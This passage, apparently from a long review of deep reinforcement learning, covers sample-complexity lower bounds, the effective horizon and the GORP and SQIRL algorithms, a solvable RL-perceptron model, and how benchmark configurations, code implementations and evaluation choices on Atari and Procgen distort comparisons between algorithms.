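The guarantee holds only if the environments share deterministic transitions, and small departures from the condition accumulate. If the shared policy can fall short by α from any state, the bound on the final shortfall includes the term 3αH, where H is the number of steps. With 30 steps and α = 0.01, that term is 0.9, while the maximum return is 1. Procgen levels also have different layouts, so the result would apply to them only through a mapping that identifies equivalent situations across levels. Malik and colleagues' lower bound implies that learning such a mapping can take exponentially many queries.

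### What worst cases imply for practice

These results may identify the structure that a successful method must find or be given. Expert demonstrations solve the lock at once, and a simulator that can start from any state removes the difficulty in Wang, Wang and Kakade's tasks. The contrast between Weak and Strong Proximity suggests that similar rewards and dynamics are a poor measure of whether skills will transfer, and that it matters more whether the same behaviour remains correct after the agent leaves its usual route. The lower bounds also show that a network's ability to represent Q\* is not enough to explain why deep RL finds good policies, because some tasks require exponentially many samples even with an exact linear representation of Q\*.

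The opposing view is that a worst case is a poor guide to the tasks people train on. One hard task is enough to prove a lower bound for a whole class, and the lock's features are random, whereas a network learns its features from the game. DQN learns many Atari games from tens of millions of frames, even though ten moves with 18 possible actions each allow trillions of sequences. Those games must therefore have structure that the lock lacks, such as rewards along the way.

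Locks do occur in practice. PPO scored zero on single hard Procgen levels even after long training, though it learned from large, varied sets of levels. The bounds are consistent with both outcomes because they describe whole classes of tasks. Predicting the outcome in a particular game requires a measure of that game's structure, and nobody can readily check whether a network's features satisfy Bellman completeness on Atari.

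## Can theory predict where deep reinforcement learning succeeds?

One candidate for predicting where deep reinforcement learning succeeds is the effective horizon, introduced in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023). It is roughly how many moves ahead an agent must search exhaustively to choose well, if it estimates the value of what follows by playing randomly. It was much better than older bounds at ranking 155 small tasks by how much experience PPO and DQN needed. But calculating it requires a complete table of what every action does in every state, and it does not account for generalisation.

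### Enumerating every state

Theorists had mostly tested bounds for individual tasks on toy problems, because calculating them requires knowing every state, transition and reward. Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of full tables of this information for 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 puzzles from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with keys and doors. Their program began at the first state, tried every action in every state it reached, and stored the results.

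The largest tasks have tens of millions of states, even though the researchers cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari games the agent chooses only two actions per second, so 50 steps are 25 seconds of play. Every task is deterministic and has a fixed starting state, so an agent can solve it by learning a single sequence of actions. The theory therefore does not have to explain how a network generalises. Each Procgen level is a separate task, with no test levels.

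Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to five million steps. They counted a task as solved only if the agent reached the highest possible return, which PPO did in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. This standard is strict enough that both algorithms failed on the first 100 steps of Freeway, where they got the chicken across the road 12 times out of a possible 13.

### Learning from random play

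The researchers then calculated the Q-function of the random policy, which gives the value of each action if all later actions are random. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest of these values was optimal.

| | PPO solves the task | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

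PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. Predicting success where the property holds and failure elsewhere is right for 75% of the tasks, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give an example of how random play can mislead. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path later forks. On the ridge, one turn wins the race and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, either turn wins with probability 3/4. A runner who turns at random wins only half the time on the ridge, so the forest looks better. But a runner who will choose the winning turn should take the ridge, because they are then certain to win.

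The property is not enough to make a task easy, either. The combination lock from the previous section has it, because only the correct first move can lead to a reward. But with 30 moves and two actions, random play after the correct first move opens the lock only about once in 540 million attempts, so an agent would need an enormous number of episodes to notice that this move has the highest value. A good measure of difficulty has to include both how far ahead the agent must look and how precisely it must estimate the values of its actions.

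### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two with a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It has two settings, k and m, and chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are A^k sequences.
2. Play m episodes for each sequence. In each episode, repeat the actions already chosen for earlier steps, carry out the sequence, then move at random until the end.
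3. Average the returns for each sequence. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep its first action.
4. Go on to the next step of the episode and repeat.

GORP would send the runner through the forest with k = 1, but with k = 2 it would try each path together with each turn and find the ridge.

If an episode has T steps, GORP plays A^k × m episodes for each of them, so the total number of steps is

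$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead k. The effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and GORP's sample complexity is T²A^H. A longer lookahead means more sequences but may need fewer random episodes for each, and H reflects the best compromise.

For the 30-move lock, H is about 30, the full length of the episode. Suppose instead that the lock awards 1 point for every correct move before the first mistake, with all the points given at the end. Every episode that starts with the correct move then scores at least 1, and every other episode scores 0. A single random episode per action is enough to tell the two actions apart, and the same is true at each later step. H is therefore 1, and GORP needs 30² × 2 = 1,800 steps. An agent can learn from delayed rewards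 without searching all the way to them, as long as random play sometimes earns part of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any H up to T, some tasks with an effective horizon of at most H require every algorithm to take on the order of T²A^H/H steps. So a large H can be an obstacle, though the theorem does not imply that every task with a large H is hard for every algorithm.

### Twenty-five seconds of Freeway

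To calculate a limit on H, let Q^k be the random policy's Q-function after k − 1 rounds of the Bellman update. If acting greedily on Q^k is optimal and no reward is negative, then

$$H_k \le k + \max \log_A \frac{Q^k V^*}{(\Delta^k)^2} + \log_A\left(6\ln(2TA^k)\right)$$

Here H_k is k + log_A(m_k), V\* is the best possible return from a state, and Δ^k is the difference between the highest value in Q^k and the next highest. The maximum is over the actions in every state that an optimal policy visits. If Δ^k halves, GORP may need four times as many random episodes.

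In the first 50 steps of Freeway there are three actions, and a lookahead of k = 1 is enough. The last term is about 3.2, and the middle term, which measures how hard the actions are to tell apart, is about 6. Together they give H ≤ 10.2, so the number of steps is at most

$$50^2 \times 3^{10.2} \approx 1.8 \times 10^8$$

The worst-case bound for a task of this size is about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO needed only 329,000 and DQN 40,000. A more careful calculation from the full table lowers the limit on H to 8.1 and the bound to 18 million steps. This is a much closer estimate, though still 55 times what PPO needed and 450 times what DQN needed.

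### How the bounds compare

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other bounds. The first is the worst case. The second is based on the covering length, which is the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. The third is based on the planning window, which is how far ahead an exhaustive search must look if it ignores all rewards beyond that point. The fourth is the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps, and applies to an algorithm that explores systematically.

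In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the bound ranks the tasks in exactly the order of difficulty found in training. The typical error is the factor by which the median prediction was too high or too low. Both measures cover only the tasks the algorithm solved.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
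| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 million | 4 million |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| The other algorithm's result | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranked the tasks by difficulty about as well as PPO's results ranked them for DQN. The product of the numbers of states, actions and steps had a smaller typical error, but it hardly distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

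The effective horizon's advantage was smaller at predicting whether an algorithm would solve a task at all. With the best cut-off for each bound, the effective horizon was right for 86% of tasks with both PPO and DQN, while the planning window was right for 75% with PPO and 85% with DQN. The 155 tasks are also not independent tests, since Freeway and Breakout each appear in eight lengths.

An algorithm based on random play can indicate how PPO will do, even though PPO soon stops playing at random. Laidlaw and colleagues show that similar bounds hold for two variants of GORP that learn in ways closer to PPO and DQN. Karwowski and Douglas suggest another reason, based on policies that choose each action as if all later actions will be random when in fact they won't be. They call this mismatch incoherence. If deep RL approximates such policies, it should do well where the mismatch is harmless.

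The evidence so far is weak. In 140 small random tasks, incoherence had a correlation of 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon and 0.40 with how often the greedy choice under random play was wrong. Neither comparison involved PPO or DQN.

### Shaped rewards and trained starting points

A practitioner would also like to know whether a change to a task will make it easier. One common change is reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, with extra reward for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. Each extra reward was the difference in some measure of progress Φ before and after a move:

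$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They then compared the predicted change in sample complexity with the actual change. The effective horizon's correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while the planning window's was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. These figures only partly support Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon captures the effect accurately. Its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. The three bounds that ignore rewards predict no change, which was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon gave some indication of which tasks shaping would help most, but it was poor at predicting by how much.

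Starting from a partly trained policy can also speed up learning. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for 82 tasks. In Atari the starting policy imitated human players, and in Procgen it came from PPO training on 500 other levels. They recalculated H with this policy in place of random play, and report that it accurately predicted the change in PPO's sample complexity, while the covering length was far off. The other three bounds stay the same whichever policy the agent starts from, because they don't depend on how it explores. The Procgen result shows a kind of transfer, in that skills from other levels can make a new level quicker to learn, but it doesn't show how well the agent would play the new level without further training.

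### Where the effective horizon fails

For the first 30 steps of Pong, the bound is about 5 billion training steps. GORP itself needed 84 million, PPO 141,000 and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to work out each step separately. They acknowledge that the effective horizon cannot capture this kind of generalisation.

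Some other errors arise because the researchers calculate an upper limit on H instead of H itself. For ten steps of the game Road Runner, that limit is 9.9, almost the whole episode. The resulting bound is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ steps, but GORP needed only 2.2 million, which corresponds to an H of about 3.5, and PPO needed 81,000.

The amount of computation required is a more basic limitation. Building and analysing the table for one task took up to five days on as many as 128 processor threads, while training PPO or DQN for five million steps usually took two to eight hours. Anyone who has the full table can also compute the best policy without deep RL. The effective horizon is therefore useful for explaining results on small tasks, but not for deciding in advance whether to train an agent on a large one.

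For full-length Atari games, Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare the algorithms' scores. On deterministic versions of seven games, GORP with k = 1 beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in another three. This suggests that random play is informative in long games too, but comparing scores does not test the bound.

### SQIRL: adding randomness and networks

GORP must be able to return to exactly the same state any number of times. If the environment is random, it may never reach the same state twice, and no fixed sequence of actions will work. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), an algorithm that replaces GORP's averages with a neural network.

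To learn a policy for step i, SQIRL plays m episodes, following the policies it has already learned for earlier steps and acting at random from step i on. A network then learns to predict the return that follows each state and action at step i + k − 1. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the targets are returns that the agent received. SQIRL then works back to step i with k − 1 rounds of fitted Q-iteration, the simplified form of DQN that Fan and colleagues analysed. The policy for step i picks the action with the highest predicted value, and SQIRL keeps this policy fixed from then on.

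The proof requires the network to generalise within the training distribution. After training on m independent examples, its average squared error on new examples from the same distribution must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m. A second condition limits how much errors grow in each round of fitted Q-iteration. Since k is small, errors build up over only a few rounds, whereas the proofs for DQN described earlier have to control them over hundreds.

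For random environments, the effective horizon becomes

$$\bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}$$

where returns lie between 0 and 1 and Δ_k is the smallest difference between the best and next-best values in any state. The sample complexity is of order T³dA^{H̄_k}/ε when k is 1. Here d measures the complexity of the network and ε is the permitted shortfall.

The guarantee is still far too loose to predict actual numbers. With 50 steps, three actions, k = 1 and Δ₁ = 0.05, A^{H̄₁} is 3/0.05² = 1,200. If d is a million, which is modest for a network with over a million weights, the bound exceeds 10¹⁴ steps even before dividing by ε.

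Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE tasks random with sticky actions, which gave each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the resulting tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the best return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Its sample complexity had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. In six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

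The researchers searched for the best k and m on every task, which helped SQIRL. The comparison is also between training runs, so getting the prediction requires training SQIRL. Its success is evidence that random exploration and ordinary supervised generalisation are enough for many of these tasks. But generalising to new states from the training distribution is much easier than generalising to new levels after training on only a few. The generalisation assumption would not hold for the agents that solved every training maze and failed on unseen ones.

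### A model that can be solved exactly

*RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Physical Review X*) uses methods from statistical physics to study typical learning instead of the worst case. The agent makes T decisions per episode. For each one, it sees a list x of D random numbers and goes left or right, depending on the sign of a weighted sum w · x. Hidden weights w\* determine the correct choice in the same way. In the basic version, the agent gets a reward only if all T decisions are correct. It then shifts its weights towards the choices it made, much like REINFORCE, the simplest method that adjusts a policy directly.

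When D is large, random variations average out and a few equations describe the whole course of learning. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between w and w\*. The probability that a single decision is correct is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Let u be the inner product of w and w\* divided by D, and let time τ be the number of episodes divided by D. If η₁ is the learning rate after a success and η₂ the rate after a failure, then

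$$\frac{du}{d\tau} = \frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,P^{T-1} - \eta_2\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

At the start ρ is 0, so each decision is right half the time. With 12 decisions and no penalty for failure, u at first grows 4,096 times more slowly than when the agent is nearly perfect, and each extra decision halves the initial speed. The model therefore predicts a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. Simulations with D = 900 closely matched the equations. As with the lock, success is at first exponentially rare, but here every success improves the weights the agent uses for all its decisions.

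The model also predicts how training choices affect learning. A penalty for failure shortens the plateau, because the agent then learns from every episode. Above a certain size, however, the penalty can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy, and just below that size learning slows sharply. When the overall size of the weights is fixed, the best schedule gradually lengthens episodes and lowers the learning rate. If the agent can be rewarded without getting all 13 decisions right, it learns faster at first but ends up less accurate, because the reward also reinforces some wrong choices.

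Patel and colleagues tested this trade-off in a modified version of the Procgen game bossfight, where the agent could only move left or right and had to survive for 100 steps. They gave agents between one and four lives in training and tested them all with one. Agents with four lives learned faster at first, but those with one life eventually did better, as predicted. The network had a single layer, so the setting was close to the theoretical model.

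A second test used a deeper network in Pong, where the agent earned a reward only if it kept the ball in play for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps. Longer targets slowed learning at first, but the agents trained on 70 steps later began to improve faster than those trained on 30 or 50. The agents trained on 90 had not overtaken them when training stopped, and none of the agents in the test had reached their final level. The Pong results therefore support the predicted slow start but leave the prediction about final accuracy largely untested.

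The model predicts the shape and order of learning curves, but not how many episodes a real game will take. It also leaves out much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. The agent's choices do not affect what it sees next, so it never has to plan. It also has no value function, so problems with bootstrapping cannot arise. Patel and colleagues propose adding both missing features, and describe a theory that combines policy learning with value learning as still elusive.

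## Do benchmarks and code match the mathematics?

Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most benchmarks lack a precise mapping between the Markov decision process (MDP) that a theorem describes and the program, with its many settings, that produces a published score. Researchers define an algorithm on an MDP, write code that approximates it, and run that code on software that may implement a different MDP from the one they had in mind. Some of the mismatch between theory and practice could therefore arise because the prediction and the measurement are for different tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by building their BRIDGE tables from the games' own software, but that is feasible only for small tasks.

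### Atari as a Markov decision process

In the usual Atari set-up, every part of the MDP that Castro examines differs from the obvious reading, in which the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the joystick positions and the reward is the points.

A single picture of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so it isn't enough to predict the next picture. Programs deal with this through frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for four frames, and frame stacking, which gives the network the last four pictures it received, each merged from two consecutive frames. The network's input covers about a quarter of a second of play and leaves out anything the agent saw earlier. Castro therefore classes the benchmark as partially observable. The console's memory would be a proper Markov state, but these agents don't receive it.

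Most software also drops joystick positions that have the same effect as others. In the game Phoenix, this leaves 8 of the 18 actions. The reduction matters for any theory in which difficulty grows with the number of action sequences, because ten moves allow 3.6 trillion sequences with 18 actions but only 1.1 billion with 8.

Following DQN, most programs also clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so that one learning rate suits every game. The agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, and it will prefer two rewards of 1 to one of 1,000. Published scores are still calculated from the original points.

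Training also discounts later rewards, but scoring does not. With four frames per action, an agent makes 15 decisions per second. If γ is 0.99, a reward one minute away counts for 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about a ten-thousandth, of its size, so even without clipping, a perfectly trained agent would take 1 point now over 1,000 points in a minute. Even a proof that DQN always reaches Q\* would not establish what score it gets, because Q\* is defined for the clipped, discounted return. Castro thinks the difference may be useful as a kind of test, but wants papers to report the discount factors for both training and scoring.

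Finally, many games give the player several lives. If the software treats a lost life as the end of an episode, the learning target includes no reward after that point, and the agent learns to avoid losing a life as if losing it ended the game. This setting is off by default in the common software libraries Gymnasium and Dopamine, but on in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. Researchers who use the defaults in different libraries can therefore train agents on different tasks while reporting results for the same game.

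Castro varied these settings for DQN, with five runs of each. Frame skipping, frame stacking, the action set and the treatment of lost lives could all greatly affect scores. Castro takes the effect of the frame settings as a further sign that the games are not MDPs from the agent's point of view. This argument is more convincing for stacking, because skipping also changes how often the agent can act.

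The choice of games can matter as much as the settings. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, their ranking depended heavily on the subset. This doesn't prove that published subsets are misleading, because if each algorithm is better at some games, some subset will always reverse their order. But researchers test on many different subsets to save computing time, and Castro recommends analysing results game by game instead of relying on an average.

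### One algorithm, five programs

Programs that implement the same algorithm can also perform differently. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues tested five popular PPO programs on 56 Atari games, with matching settings and five runs per game. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines (the original PPO program) beat a human tester's score in half of their runs. RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%, which Hundal and colleagues attribute to critical bugs.

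Even the three better programs differed significantly in nine games. One cause was that Baselines let an episode run past 108,000 frames (half an hour of play), while the other two stopped it there. Giving Baselines the same limit cut its Atlantis score from 2.09 million to 0.85 million and removed the differences in three of the nine games. In Chopper Command, Baselines still scored about 900 while the others scored over 5,500, and nobody found out why. Some of the nine differences may be due to chance, since 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives, but a difference as large as Chopper Command's is very unlikely to be.

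Differences like these can change a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments from an earlier study of the best settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements. They used a different DDPG program, and two of the three conclusions changed. In the original study, for instance, a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat both alternatives, but in the repeat a network with two layers of 100 units did just as well. They also found 23 papers that treated programs for the same algorithm as interchangeable.

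### How many runs a comparison needs

The same program also gives different results from run to run, because it starts from random weights and explores at random. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) brought this problem to wide attention in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, which tested four algorithms under different settings, environments, codebases and random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). In their tests, two groups of runs of the same program differed significantly when only the seeds had changed, a result that *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) singles out as the most shocking.

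In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 decisions, just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Most papers had reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much a reported result could vary. They concluded that a reliable median score needs 50 to 100 runs, which few research groups have the computing power for.

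Agarwal and colleagues also found that one published ranking depended on the scoring method. The paper on the algorithm CURL reported the best score reached during training, whereas the older algorithm DER had been scored at the end of training. When both were judged by their best score during training, DER scored far above CURL. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less between small samples than the median.

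### Rankings that change with more training

More runs don't help if an experiment stops at an unrepresentative point. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that many Atari 100k papers assumed the best algorithms at 200 million frames would also be the best after 100,000 decisions. These papers therefore compared new methods with complex descendants of C51 and left out simpler algorithms, such as the 2016 dueling network, which computes the value of a state and the advantage of each action separately and then adds them.

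Korkmaz trained seven older algorithms on Atari 100k. The table gives their scores as percentages, where 0 is the score from random play and 100 is a human tester's score.

| Algorithm | Median game | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Double DQN | 9.2 | 31.7 | 3.4 |
| Dueling network | 23.0 | 29.2 | 7.6 |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4 | 27.9 | 2.7 |
| C51 | 9.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
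| QR-DQN | 8.2 | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 20.5 | 0.9 |

The dueling network's median was more than twice that of any other algorithm, though Double DQN and C51 had slightly higher means. QR-DQN and IQN were designed as improvements on C51 but did worse than it here. The omission affected claims about newer methods. DrQ, which adds altered copies of the screen images to a dueling network's training data, had a reported gain of 82% over DER, but its gain over the plain dueling network was 11%. A later reimplementation of DrQ did worse than the dueling network.

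One weakness of the comparison is that Korkmaz gave all the older algorithms the settings from the DrQ paper. Those settings were chosen for a method built on the dueling network and may suit that network better than the other algorithms. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) studied which settings carry over between training regimes. Castro cites their work as evidence that rankings depend on the settings and the length of training.

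Two other techniques also had larger effects in longer training runs. Pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights during training, brought no gain on Atari 100k but a significant one at 40 million frames, according to *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024). *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that smaller batches made little difference at 100,000 steps but much more at 30 million frames.

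Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason to expect reversals, using a known bound for agents with linear features. Over K episodes of H steps, with d features, regret is of order

$$H\left(d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K\right)$$

where I measures how far the features are from satisfying linear Bellman completeness. The first term is the cost of learning d weights, and the second is the cost of features that can't represent the values exactly. Compare 10 features with an I of 0.05 and 100 features with an I of 0.001. Leaving out H and constants, regret after 40,000 episodes is about 8,300 with 10 features and 20,400 with 100. After 4 million episodes, it is about 652,000 with 10 and 240,000 with 100. The small set of features is better at first because the agent learns its weights quickly, but its errors never go away. The theorem compares the worst cases of two classes of tasks, so it proves that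 rankings can reverse without predicting when they will do so on Atari.

### Scores below random play

Results on Procgen also depend on choices that papers seldom discuss. Keshari trained PPO on eight games, with 8 million training steps and six runs per game, three with each of two network designs. The table compares scores on the same unseen levels for random play, the trained networks when they sampled their actions, and the same networks when they always took the most probable action.

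| Game (unseen levels) | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, agents averaged 5.1 times the random score when they sampled their actions, but scored below it in all six runs when they always took the most probable action. In fruitbot, taking the most probable action did better than sampling, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. The generalisation gap can also be misleading. Miner's gap was 1.55 with sampled actions and 0.61 with the most probable ones, so the agents seemed to generalise better when they were playing worse than random.

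One possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. If a network splits the probability of going left among three equivalent actions, a single worse action can end up with the highest probability. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, and scores in miner and heist didn't improve. A more likely cause is the endlessly repeated move from Ghosh's maze example, but the experiment doesn't isolate this.

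Keshari then checked the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them test agents on unseen levels, and when an agent learns a policy directly, all eleven sample its actions. Nine do not explicitly choose how to select actions in testing, so they inherit sampling from a default or from the training routine. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Each project treats training and test levels alike, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. But someone who switches to the most probable action, thinking the change harmless, may measure a very different policy.

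Beating random play is also a low standard. The dodgeball agents clearly beat it, scoring 1.09 against 0.47, but an agent trained without seeing the screen scores 1.5 on Procgen's own scale. Keshari's agents had little training, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger agents.

### Solving a simulator or learning in the world

The right way to measure an agent depends on what the experiment is for. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, separate two uses of simulators that papers often confuse. In one, the goal is to find the best policy for the simulator itself, so the researcher may run hundreds of copies at once, reset the game to any state, discard failed runs and keep the best policy found. In the other, the simulator stands in for a place where an agent will have to learn while operating, such as a water treatment plant. There is only one plant, nobody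 can reset it, and every mistake made while learning has real consequences.

PPO and PQN usually train on many copies of a game, which suits the first purpose. Vandergrift and colleagues ran PQN on 128 copies of a miniature Asterix and on a single copy. With one copy, it learned much more slowly and needed longer stretches of play between updates to recover its performance. The distinction also matters in theory, because Wang, Wang and Kakade's tasks are hard only for an agent that cannot restart the simulator from a state of its choice.

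Tuning is a less obvious problem. Rainbow has 25 settings, and researchers usually try many values and report only the best. In a real plant, the failed attempts would count too. Vandergrift and colleagues ask authors to state their intended use and keep to its limits.

### Experiments that explain

Castro's main proposal, also modest, is that papers should state exactly how their code and benchmark correspond to the formal problem, including the length of training, the discount factors, and which games they used for tuning and which for testing. Castro also wants researchers to spend less effort on beating the previous best score, and more on finding out why a method works. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) calls the first competitive testing and the second scientific testing. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited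 in Reinforcement Learning Research*, add that competitive testing often needs too much computation to reliably detect differences between algorithms, whereas a controlled experiment on one question need not be so demanding.

The Behaviour Suite, or bsuite, is a set of such experiments. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) designed each task to test one ability, run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, and come in a range of sizes. In the memory task, the agent sees either +1 or −1 at the start and has to repeat it N steps later. DQN, which had no working memory, failed whenever N was above 1. A version of A2C with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to N = 30 and then fell abruptly to chance. Its training algorithm passed errors back through 30 steps, so in this case theory predicted where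 the agent would fail.

Another task, deep sea, is similar to the lock with a row of squares. The agent descends a grid of N rows, choosing left or right at each step. Each move right carries a small penalty, but going right every time earns a reward of 1, which random play achieves on average once in 2^N episodes. Osband and colleagues tested sizes from 10 to 50 with 10,000 episodes each. Only Bootstrapped DQN, a variant designed to explore, could handle the large grids. Results across a range of sizes can be used to test a claim about how difficulty grows, whereas a single Atari score can't.

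Mannor and Tamar (2023) argue in *Towards Deployable RL* that researchers tune algorithms to artificial benchmarks, concentrate on sample complexity when engineering time often costs more, and seldom report failures. They also consider much of the theory detached from practice, because it assumes few states and ignores the prior knowledge that goes into a working system. They propose replacing benchmarks with "challenges", problems from fields such as medicine or manufacturing where progress is valuable whatever method achieves it. Theorists would tie their models to these problems, and papers would report computing power in "weight classes".

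This differs from Castro's aim. A careful experiment on a toy task may never help a factory, but a team that solves a factory's problem with heavy engineering may learn little about which part of the algorithm mattered. Mannor and Tamar accept this limitation because they think reinforcement learning is currently uneconomical to deploy.

### The case for performance benchmarks

Osband and colleagues built bsuite to help researchers understand reinforcement learning agents, but they defend making practical progress before theory can explain it. For years, much of the machine learning field preferred methods with convex training problems, which are easier to analyse. Researchers returned to neural networks after the networks clearly beat those methods on image recognition benchmarks, and theorists followed several years later. DQN's Atari scores likewise came before any theory that could explain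 them.

High scores can also be valuable in themselves. Vandergrift and colleagues cite AlphaTensor, which treated matrix multiplication as a game and settled whether a standard method for four-by-four matrices was optimal. That result is useful whether or not the agent could learn to work in a factory. Small diagnostic tasks don't show whether an agent can combine memory, exploration and planning in one game, so Osband and colleagues offer their diagnostic suite, bsuite, as a complement to larger benchmarks.

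Castro defends Atari too, even though its scores now leave little room for improvement. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so they are less likely to favour a particular research idea than tasks that researchers invent for their own methods. The games are also varied and familiar, and other researchers have extended them with random transitions, continuous actions and object lists. Most of the faults described here lie in how people configure, run and compare experiments, so they would also affect a new set of games.

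## Which changes to training improve transfer?

LEEP and EDE change how an agent acts or explores when it is unsure, while distillation and separate value networks change what its features have to predict. Researchers have also changed the agent's network, its training environments and the information it receives. These methods require different amounts of knowledge about the test environment. A penalty on large weights requires none, but varying a simulator's friction helps only if someone expects friction to differ at test time.

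### Regularisation in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels to test four standard methods from supervised learning. Without these methods, their deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, solved 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. Data augmentation covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, so the agent could not rely on any one patch. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch.

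Cobbe and colleagues found that dropout, a weight penalty, data augmentation and batch normalisation each improved play on new levels. Dropout helped less than the weight penalty and needed twice as much training. Combining the other three methods was only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which led the researchers to suspect that they address similar causes of poor generalisation.

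Adding randomness helped more than any of these methods. One test sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and another gave PPO a larger bonus for varied actions. These runs were twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison is not exact. The result fits the argument that agents learn too little about states off their usual route, since random moves take them there. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining randomness with the other methods and did not know why.

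Farebrother and colleagues found that a weight penalty and dropout can also help DQN in alternative modes of Atari games. Adding randomness is less dependable. Zhang and colleagues found that sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent overfitting in mazes.

### Averaging over the screen

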